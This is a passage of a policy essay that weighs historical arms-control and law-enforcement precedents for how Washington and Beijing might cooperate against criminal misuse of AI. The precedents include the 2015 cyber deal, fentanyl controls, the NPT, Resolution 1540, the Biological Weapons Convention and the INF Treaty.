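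The American security company FireEye counted break-ins by 72 groups that it believed were based in China. The number fell from more than 60 a month in early 2013 to fewer than ten in May 2016. But the fall began in mid-2014 and was steepest in the summer of 2015, before the presidents made their agreement. Hacking also continued afterwards. CrowdStrike, another security company, reported attempts against seven American companies within about three weeks of the deal, and FireEye saw 13 Chinese groups breaking into company networks between September 2015 and June 2016.

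Several things probably contributed to the decline. In May 2014, American prosecutors had charged five Chinese army officers with hacking. Xi was reorganising the army and cracking down on officers who hacked for private profit. In the summer of 2015, US officials let it be known that they were preparing sanctions, which would have embarrassed Xi just before a state visit. Some hackers may also have become harder to spot, and FireEye could count only the break-ins it detected.

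The agreement seems to have worked best while Washington could make a credible threat. In terms of the tables, the sanctions reduced the payoff from cheating. American companies could also observe compliance on their own networks, so nobody had to inspect Chinese military sites. By 2018 relations were much worse, and a senior NSA official said China had gone well beyond what the agreement allowed. That December, American prosecutors charged two Chinese men with a long hacking campaign they linked to China's Ministry of State Security.

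This record supports a modest hope for cooperation on AI. Two rivals reached an agreement on hacking despite deep suspicion, and the hacking it covered declined for a while. But under the agreement, each government mainly had to restrain its own hackers. To catch independent criminals, a government must spend money and effort protecting foreigners, which it may find less urgent.

### Fentanyl

Cooperation on drugs is a closer parallel to joint restraint on AI, because the offenders are private companies and gangs. In May 2019 China put legal controls on all drugs related to fentanyl, a very strong synthetic opioid, and shipments of finished fentanyl from China to the United States dropped sharply. Chinese suppliers then began selling the ingredients to Mexican gangs, which made the drug themselves. A gang that loses access to one AI model may adapt similarly.

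In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. Beijing responded by suspending talks on several subjects unrelated to Taiwan, including counternarcotics, transnational crime and legal help in criminal cases. The two governments agreed to resume counternarcotics work only when Biden and Xi met in November 2023, 15 months later. A joint working group first met in January 2024, and China placed three more fentanyl ingredients under control that September.

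American deaths involving synthetic opioids fell by more than a third between 2023 and 2024. Peter Reuter and colleagues argued in *Science* in January 2026 that a fentanyl shortage was part of the reason, and that Chinese action against chemical suppliers might have contributed to the shortage. They couldn't prove this, and treatment and the overdose antidote naloxone may also have saved many lives. Some of the people most at risk had also already died.

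If the Chinese action did help, cooperation against private offenders can save many lives even when the two governments distrust each other. But the 2022 suspension shows how easily such cooperation can become a bargaining tool. The AI talks run the same risk, since they are part of the trade consultations and the trade truce expires in January 2027. A suspension would also do more damage in AI than in drugs, because a warning about an attack in progress is useless after a few days, while a few months without drug talks might let some shipments through.

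### Calls that nobody answered

The incident channel also has to work in a crisis, and earlier lines between the two capitals often haven't. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* reports that American officials couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. In April 2001 an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan, killing the Chinese pilot and forcing the American crew to make an emergency landing. For hours, Chinese officials did not take the American ambassador's calls. In February 2023 the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart right after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon. Beijing refused, saying Washington had not created the right atmosphere.

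Part of the problem is that a Chinese official who answers a call before senior leaders have agreed on a position risks saying the wrong thing. Refusing a call can also signal anger. And some Chinese officers think a reliable hotline would encourage American forces to take more risks near China, because those forces would believe a call could always calm things down.

Calls have gone through in other crises. In October 2020, American intelligence suggested that Chinese leaders feared an American attack. General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, called his Chinese counterpart to say that none was coming, and called him again the following January. Beijing wanted the reassurance those calls offered, whereas the calls of 2001 and 2023 were about clashes for which it blamed the Americans.

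Chinese officials would have little reason to ignore a US warning that a gang was about to use AI to attack a hospital in Chengdu. They might well ignore a warning that someone in Shanghai was attacking a hospital in Chicago, since it would sound like an accusation. A channel for such warnings would probably work better if technical staff could answer factual questions without first asking political leaders for permission.

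### Safety technology for a rival

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, has studied when the United States helps other nuclear powers keep their weapons safe. His 2024 article "Keep Your Enemies Safer" compares American dealings with the Soviet Union in the 1960s, Russia and China in the 1990s, and Pakistan after 2001. He argues that a government's willingness to help isn't always enough, because the nature of the technology also matters.

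The first permissive action links, which lock nuclear weapons, were simple enough to share safely, but later safety systems were more complicated. Explaining them required long conversations between specialists, who might reveal a secret by answering an innocent question. American and Russian scientists managed such conversations in the 1990s partly because they already knew one another from joint work on monitoring nuclear tests. American and Chinese laboratories had begun to build similar contacts, but these collapsed in 1999 when a congressional report accused China of stealing American warhead designs.

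Four cases about nuclear weapons can't prove a rule for AI, especially as private companies hold most of the AI knowledge. But the argument helps explain which AI subjects Washington and Beijing might cooperate on first. They can agree on a form for reporting incidents without having worked together before. Working together on methods that stop people from removing a model's safeguards would be much harder, because the specialists would have to discuss how their best models work.

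RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) draws similar advice from the nuclear locks. It recommends avoiding technical cooperation that might improve Chinese AI and focusing on incident reporting and risk management. It also argues that cooperation in a future emergency may depend on contacts that experts make now.

### Whether to ease tensions first

In *To Blunt the Threat of Harm From AI* (2023), the journalist Robert Wright argues that Washington should improve relations with Beijing first. He expects effective AI rules to require detailed, intrusive monitoring and frequent revision, which governments will resist in a cold war. He cites Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, who thinks the two countries cannot govern AI responsibly while they are bitter competitors.

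George Chen of The Asia Group, an American advisory firm, similarly told The Straits Times that the substance of the current talks "will come only after mutual trust is built", and that the two sides could leave sensitive subjects such as distillation for later meetings. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that both sides must be open to a deal before methods of verification matter, and that even then each will be tempted to hold out for better terms.

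Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told The Straits Times that the alert system doesn't require strategic trust, only an admission that both countries are vulnerable. A War on the Rocks article on the history of arms control finds that states have reached agreements in tense periods as well as calm ones. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), by specialists from the Institute for Security and Technology, says that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an emergency forces them to.

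Wright and Sun disagree largely because they have different kinds of cooperation in mind. Wright means intrusive monitoring, and Coe and Vaynman's history supports him, because states that fear attack rarely let inspectors in. Sun means warnings, which the United States and China can exchange while remaining rivals. The events of 2026 support Sun on this narrower point, since Bessent and He Lifeng held their AI session twelve days after the distillation charge.

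The claim that small projects build trust has less support. In 2016 the two countries opened a joint centre for nuclear security outside Beijing, a narrow, practical project. NTI (2026), the American non-profit that now helps run unofficial meetings there, says competition has since derailed the official work. Experts from both countries still met at the centre in July 2026. So the project preserved some useful contacts, but it didn't stop relations between the governments from getting worse.

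Jane Vaynman argues in her 2026 book that domestic uncertainty caused by a change of leader or by social unrest can also make arms control possible, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026). Trump's sudden interest in guardrails may be an example, since it came while he was under pressure over technology outages. But a promise made under such pressure could weaken once the pressure eases.

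The two governments can start with warnings and harmless test messages while relations are bad, and leave intrusive checks on laboratories until relations or the technology for private checking improves. Waiting for a general reconciliation before exchanging any warnings would leave hospitals and power grids exposed in the meantime, and that reconciliation might never come.

### How to tell whether the incident channel works

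Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told The Straits Times that the real question is whether the two sides will use the alert system effectively.

Regular drills are the easiest test of a communication channel between the two governments. Each side could send two unannounced messages a month, some at night or on public holidays, and record how long someone with authority took to reply. Getting nearly all replies within an hour would show that the channel was at least staffed. A channel answered only during office hours in Beijing or Washington would be of little use against a fast-moving AI agent.

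Real warnings would be better evidence, but simply counting them could mislead, because a year without messages might mean that there were no serious incidents or that nobody reported them. Investigators could check how many of the cross-border attacks that later became public had been the subject of early warnings through the channel. If only two out of ten had, they could then ask whether companies had failed to tell their governments or governments had failed to tell each other. They should also check whether each warning led someone to repair a system, close an account or make an arrest.

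Each government also needs to know whether the other exploits the flaws reported to it. After reporting a flaw, the sender could watch decoy computers that appear to have the same flaw. A sudden rise in attacks on them wouldn't prove that the receiving government was responsible, since criminals might have found the flaw independently. But if attacks repeatedly rose after warnings, the sender would have good reason to stop describing flaws.

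The two governments could publish the number of warnings, the typical time to reply and the share that led to action, without publishing any of the messages. The companies that supply most of the information could then judge whether reporting was worth the effort.

The hardest test of the channel would be whether both sides still answered promptly during a dispute about something else, such as another American politician's visit to Taiwan or a new round of chip controls. That kind of dispute stopped cooperation on fentanyl for 15 months.

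## Whether agreements between major powers bind the major powers

A channel that survived such a dispute would help both governments fight gangs, but wouldn't require either to change its own conduct. Rival powers have agreed on rules against dangerous technology several times since the 1960s. Most of those rules restrained other countries or private traffickers more than the powers that wrote them, though at least one made those powers destroy weapons they already had.

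### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

In 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. More than 30 have explored the option, but only nine have them now. This is partly because of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which the United States and the Soviet Union drafted together and opened for signature in 1968.

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 count as nuclear-weapon states. These are the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. They promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help other countries make them. All other members promise never to acquire them, and must let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check their nuclear material. In return they keep the right to peaceful nuclear technology, and every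 member promises in Article VI to negotiate on disarmament. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

In a 2015 article, Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain why the United States and the Soviet Union, though enemies, enforced the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty together. Both had learned that an ally with a bomb is harder to control. France tested one in 1960 and left NATO's military command six years later. China, whose programme had started with Soviet help, tested one in 1964 while it was breaking with Moscow. But a superpower that punished a country for seeking the bomb risked driving it to the other side. The two superpowers therefore colluded, so that neither would rescue a country the other was pressuring.

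Coe and Vaynman argue that the superpowers had the resources to coerce a few countries only because most complied willingly. Suppose 30 countries could build a bomb, stopping each one takes 10 units of resources, and the superpowers will commit no more than 50. Stopping all 30 would take 300 units, but if the treaty's bargain satisfies 26 of them, stopping the other four takes 40.

In August 1977, Soviet officials told Washington that they had spotted what looked like a nuclear test site in South Africa. American intelligence confirmed it, and Western governments pressed South Africa to call off the test. No test took place, but South Africa secretly built six bombs before dismantling them. Bell and colleagues (2023) credit American policy with coercing or persuading West Germany, South Korea, Sweden and Taiwan to give up their programmes. They also describe deals that only kept the Israeli,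 South African and Pakistani arsenals hidden. In the 1980s, Washington kept sending aid to Pakistan despite its bomb programme because it wanted Pakistani help against Soviet troops in Afghanistan.

Coe and Vaynman conclude that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and its enforcement substantially reduced the number of nuclear states, which earlier studies had doubted. The effect is hard to measure because the countries most willing to join were those with no interest in a bomb. American promises to defend allies such as Japan also gave those allies less reason to want one. Still, the treaty gave governments a common rule to enforce, and there are nine nuclear powers, far fewer than Kennedy expected.

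### The promise to disarm

The identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that Washington and Moscow presented in 1967 contained no article on disarmament. Countries without nuclear weapons demanded one, and got what Gibbons (2021) describes as a "watered down" response. Article VI commits all members to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race "at an early date" and on disarmament. It sets no number of warheads and no deadline, and nobody inspects the five nuclear powers' arsenals under the treaty.

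Those powers have usually argued that the article requires them only to negotiate. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that they must also bring the negotiations to a conclusion, but its opinion wasn't binding. In 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested 67 nuclear weapons, sued all nine nuclear-armed states for failing to disarm. Only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the court's general authority, and the court dismissed those three cases without deciding whether the countries had broken the law.

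The world had about 38,000 nuclear warheads when the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, and about 70,000 in 1986. It has about 12,000 today, mainly because the Cold War ended and Washington and Moscow made separate agreements. New START, the last treaty limiting their long-range arsenals, expired in February 2026. China has roughly doubled its arsenal since 2020, to about 600 warheads by independent estimates.

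In May 2026 the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without consensus. That October a UN committee voted 150 to 7 for a resolution asking the nuclear powers to meet their disarmament obligations. China and Russia voted against it and the United States abstained, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026). Countries tired of waiting had already written a separate treaty that bans nuclear weapons. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted that treaty's first review conference, the Indian outlet ETV Bharat reported in December.

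Restraint by the major powers does not always lead other countries to show restraint. Scheinman (2021) points out that India and Pakistan tested nuclear bombs in 1998, while the United States and Russia were making deep cuts to their arsenals. India and Pakistan feared each other, and American cuts did little to change that. The unequal bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty does more damage to enforcement. Egypt has refused the IAEA's stricter inspections and has long complained that Israel stays outside the treaty. Gibbons notes that Russia and China have nevertheless agreed to help with Egypt's planned reactor.

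### A rule aimed at non-state actors

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) binds governments, so a private trafficker could do a great deal without breaking it. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer, ran a network that sold equipment and designs for making nuclear weapons. In October 2003, Western governments stopped a ship carrying his network's centrifuge parts to Libya. The parts came from a factory in Malaysia, which then had no comprehensive controls on such exports.

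The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540 (2004)* is the closest precedent for joint restraint. According to its summary, it forbids governments to support non-state actors that seek nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and requires governments to pass and enforce laws against such attempts. Governments must also guard dangerous materials, police their borders and control exports.

The Council adopted the resolution unanimously under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which makes it binding on every UN member. Chatham House's *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004) notes that this was much quicker than writing a treaty. Each government reports its laws to a committee. The committee can point out gaps and help governments find technical assistance, but it can't inspect a laboratory or fine anyone. Chatham House expected the result to depend largely on whether the committee and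 supportive governments could get the whole world to act.

By April 2006, 129 governments had sent a first report, and by 2016, 176 out of 193 had. Participation was good, but a report shows only which laws a country says it has. Controls on biological materials have lagged behind those on nuclear ones. Malaysia adopted a broad export control law in 2010, which would make it easier to prosecute another factory like Khan's. The resolution didn't stop Islamic State, which controlled its own territory, from using mustard agent in Syria in 2015.

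Many governments objected to the way the Council made the rule. A treaty binds only the countries that join it, but here 15 governments told all the others to change their criminal law. The five permanent members had discussed the American draft for months before opening the debate to the ten elected members, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Security Council Resolution 1540*. Datan's *Security Council Resolution 1540* (2005) describes how the text narrowed into a code of conduct that the five could accept. Pakistan, an elected member at the time, voted for the resolution but argued that a body whose permanent members kept their own nuclear weapons was a poor choice to enforce nonproliferation.

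The UN Security Council resolution exempts governments through its definition of a non-state actor. A footnote defines one as someone "not acting under the lawful authority of any State", so a scientist in an army laboratory doesn't count. Bessent's promise to keep AI models from "nonstate actors" has the same limit. The resolution's preamble mentions disarmament, but none of the new duties require it.

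Even so, the resolution places some obligations on the states that wrote it. The United States and China must control their own exporters, just as Malaysia must. A similar rule for AI would require both governments to control developers at home, which neither fully does now, but it would not restrict their armies or intelligence services.

### The treaty Moscow joined and broke

Every member of the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, including the major powers, promises not to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. The United States had announced the end of its programme in 1969. The Soviet Union helped to write the convention, joined it, and then greatly expanded its programme.

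Much of the new work took place inside Biopreparat, an organisation founded in 1973 that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. The wider programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Ken Alibek, a senior official who moved to the United States in 1992, said it could make anthrax and smallpox by the ton. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Moscow didn't admit to the programme until 1992.

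The convention did not provide for inspections. A member that suspected another could complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Weapons research was also easy to hide, because a vaccine laboratory needs much of the same equipment and staff. Some Soviet scientists believed the Americans were cheating too, which made their own work seem defensive to them.

A laboratory that tests a model's hacking skill in order to defend hospitals learns things useful for attacking them, and an outsider can't easily tell whether its main purpose is defence or attack. The Biological Weapons Convention faces the same two problems and has been hard to fix. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system, arguing that it would miss cheats while exposing the secrets of companies and biodefence laboratories.

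If governments are free to hold dangerous material, insiders can also steal it. In 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five Americans. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, though he died before trial and a scientific review found that the genetic evidence alone couldn't prove it. An employee could likewise steal an army's unpublished AI model for hacking. So a rule that exempts armies is also weaker against criminals than it seems.

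### Votes on autonomous weapons

The major powers have been resisting binding limits on autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without further human intervention. The UN General Assembly's disarmament committee has voted on the subject every year since 2023. In 2024 it voted 161 to 3, with 13 abstentions, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024). When the full Assembly voted a month later, Russia was among the three opponents and China abstained, while the United States neither opposed the measure nor abstained.

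By 29 October 2026 the United States had joined the opponents of negotiating rules for "killer robots". That day a UN resolution calling for negotiations passed by 163 votes to 5, according to The Times of Israel's *UN to debate rules for 'killer robots'*. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against it, and China abstained. An expert quoted in the article calls China's position "carefully cultivated ambiguity". The same expert says in Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"* that China favours binding rules "when conditions have matured", which allows it to support a treaty without saying when.

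These votes also matter for non-state actors. The 2025 resolution, passed by 156 to 5, warned that autonomous weapons could spread to "unauthorized recipients and non-State actors", according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). An army that builds cheap drones in huge numbers makes this spread more likely.

General Assembly resolutions aren't binding, so the question of autonomous weapons moved to Geneva in November 2026, where the 128 members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons held a review conference. They decide by consensus, so each member has a veto. Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed negotiating a binding instrument, while the United States wanted a five-year process leading to a non-binding one. According to Tariq Rauf, a former IAEA official quoted in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a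 Dead End* (Deen, 2026), Russia blocked the formal opening in a dispute over the European Union's right to speak, so delegates met informally all week. Rauf says they finally agreed to "elaborate" an instrument during 2027 and 2028, and dropped the words "prohibitions and restrictions" at Russia's insistence.

*UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome of the UN talks on autonomous weapons a "significant achievement" because a binding treaty remains possible. But a government that opposes binding rules can still veto them in 2028. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (CNA, 2026) reports that campaigners mainly blamed Russia and the United States. The conference ended two days after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, where, by Bessent's account, they agreed to keep humans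 involved in military decisions.

A year after Biden and Xi affirmed human control over the use of nuclear weapons, the United States, now under Trump, voted against a UN resolution demanding human control of nuclear command systems. UN records list the resolution as adopted. The United States also opposed a resolution on military AI similar to one it had backed in 2024, saying the text risked leading to global governance, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. These votes may reflect a general dislike of UN rules more than any wish to give machines control of nuclear weapons, but they still show how easily a new president can back away from a political statement.

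Countries that want a treaty could write one without the major powers, as they did with landmines in 1997 and cluster bombs in 2008. Those treaties led many armies to destroy their stocks. China, Russia and the United States joined neither, and the United States sent cluster bombs to Ukraine in 2023.

### A treaty that limited both its authors

In December 1987 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles, nuclear or conventional, with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By June 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

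Each side gave up something to remove a weapon it feared. Soviet leaders worried that American Pershing II missiles in West Germany could reach them within minutes, and Soviet SS-20 missiles threatened every capital in Western Europe. Gorbachev also wanted to spend less on the army. Both governments expected to gain less by cheating than they would lose if the other side brought its missiles back.

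Cheating was also hard to hide. Missiles of this kind are big, and since the treaty allowed none, a single one proved a violation. Inspectors watched missiles being destroyed and visited bases at short notice. For 13 years, Americans lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk and checked what left it, while Soviet (later Russian) inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

Even a strong agreement can fail when inspections end and a third power isn't covered. Inspections under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty ended in 2001, and the United States withdrew from the treaty in August 2019. Washington had accused Moscow since 2014 of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied. *The Good Old Days of the Cold War*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, describes the two governments trading accusations about the INF Treaty at an international meeting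 on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. American officials also complained that China, which had never joined the INF Treaty, was free to build hundreds of the missiles it banned.

| Agreement | What its authors had to give up | Who could check them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPT, 1968 | Nothing by a fixed date | Nobody, as far as their weapons were concerned | Few new nuclear states; far more warheads until 1986 |
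| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | All biological weapons | Nobody | Moscow secretly expanded its programme |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | All ground-launched missiles of certain ranges | Each other, on site | 2,692 missiles destroyed; collapse in 2019 |
| Resolution 1540, 2004 | No weapons, but they must control their own exporters | A committee that reads reports | Many new laws, unevenly enforced |

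### Terms that would bind Washington and Beijing

If the United States and China modeled an AI agreement on UN Security Council Resolution 1540, which aims to keep weapons of mass destruction from non-state actors, they would remain free to do what they forbid criminals to do. To bind themselves, they would have to ban acts regardless of who commits them. For example, a ban on non-state actors using AI to shut down hospitals would not apply to an intelligence officer. He would be covered if both governments promised not to carry out such attacks, pay for them or tolerate them on their territory.

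The text would also need a limit clear enough that others could tell if a government broke it. The promise to "negotiate in good faith" was vague enough to let the number of warheads nearly double. The two governments could instead agree to ban anyone in either country from publishing a model that scores above a set level on a hacking test, including models funded by the military. Anyone could download a published model and test it. If a government broke a promise not to launch cyberattacks on hospitals, the victims would have evidence on their own computers, though investigators might still disagree about who was responsible. Promises about work inside military laboratories would need the more intrusive verification methods, most of which aren't ready.

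Each side must also be able to penalize the other for cheating. Under the INF Treaty, if one side cheated, the other could start building missiles again. Under an AI agreement, the US could withhold chip licences and China could withhold rare earths. These penalties are stronger than stopping the exchange of warnings, which would mostly hurt hospitals, but they would also tie the agreement more closely to trade disputes.

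The two governments would need other countries' help to reach developers such as Mistral, and those countries could ask for something in return. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty originally ran for 25 years. In 1995 its members extended it indefinitely, so countries without nuclear weapons lost their best chance to make renewal depend on disarmament. If other countries accepted US-China rules on AI for five years at a time, they could refuse to renew the rules if the two powers broke their promises. But they would have to agree among themselves, and the rival American and Chinese blocs already make that difficult.

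Domestic law can make an international promise last longer than the leader who gave it. A 1990 US law made it a crime for anyone to develop biological weapons, so an American official who broke the Biological Weapons Convention could go to prison. A similar law against AI attacks on hospitals would bind later presidents until Congress repealed it. A Chinese version would restrain China's leaders less, because China's courts answer to the Communist Party.

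Neither government is likely to accept all of these terms. The Trump administration opposes global rules for AI, and the two armies are competing to build autonomous weapons. A ban on peacetime AI attacks on hospitals is the most likely place to start, since neither country gains much from such attacks and both have many hospitals to protect. A ban covering power grids would be harder to agree on, because both armies probably want to be able to shut down the other's grid in a war.

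### Entrenching two powers

If Washington and Beijing agreed only to restrain criminals and terrorists, critics would say the deal turned the two powers' temporary lead in AI into a permanent privilege. The two governments would keep for themselves the models they judged too dangerous for everyone else, and a country that later learned to build one would be breaking a rule it had no part in writing.

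The NPT lends some support to this objection. It has recognised the same five nuclear powers since 1968 and offers no way for a sixth to join them. Indian officials called this "nuclear apartheid". China made a similar complaint in the 1960s, when it denounced the treaty as a plot by Washington and Moscow to protect their monopoly, but it joined in 1992 as one of the five. Hedley Bull's doubts about the superpowers came from the same inequality. Excluded countries could lose more with AI, because nuclear weapons are easier to do without than a technology that reads medical scans and writes software.

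Supporters reply that partial restraint is better than none. Most countries without nuclear weapons joined the NPT because they didn't want their neighbours to have them either, and they were safer for it even though the five recognised nuclear powers kept theirs. A clinic in Nairobi would gain in the same way if fewer gangs could get a model able to break into its computers. Greminger thinks a shared perception of threat may be enough to get even strategic rivals to negotiate. If Washington and Beijing had to restrain their own armies before doing anything about gangs, they might do nothing about either.

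A partial deal can also lead to further agreements. On the day the NPT opened for signature, President Lyndon Johnson announced that Washington and Moscow would begin talks on limiting their own missiles. The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia delayed those talks, but they produced the first limits in 1972. Critics can point out that the number of warheads kept rising for another 14 years.

The United States and China may find it harder to enforce an unequal deal than the Cold War superpowers did. Most countries then depended on one of two blocs, and Coe and Vaynman's account relies on both superpowers being willing to press their friends. Under a similar deal on AI, Washington would have to stop a French developer from publishing a dangerous model, and Beijing would have to refuse to supply the chips that developer needed to continue without American help. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects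 and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation*, from January 2026, argues that rivalry among Washington, Beijing and Moscow is already eroding the nuclear rules that superpower cooperation once supported.

The more other countries have to give up under a deal, the more it would entrench the two powers. Other countries would give up little by screening orders for dangerous genetic material, and the two powers would gain no special status from it. They would give up somewhat more under a ban on publishing models with an expert virologist's skills, but a clinic could still use other free models. They would give up the most under the Friedman-Mundie trading zone, because they would have to adopt rules written in Washington and Beijing or lose access to both markets. The narrow measures are therefore worth having even if neither power accepts any limit on itself. For broader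 measures, other countries would have good reason to demand that the rules apply to the American and Chinese governments too.
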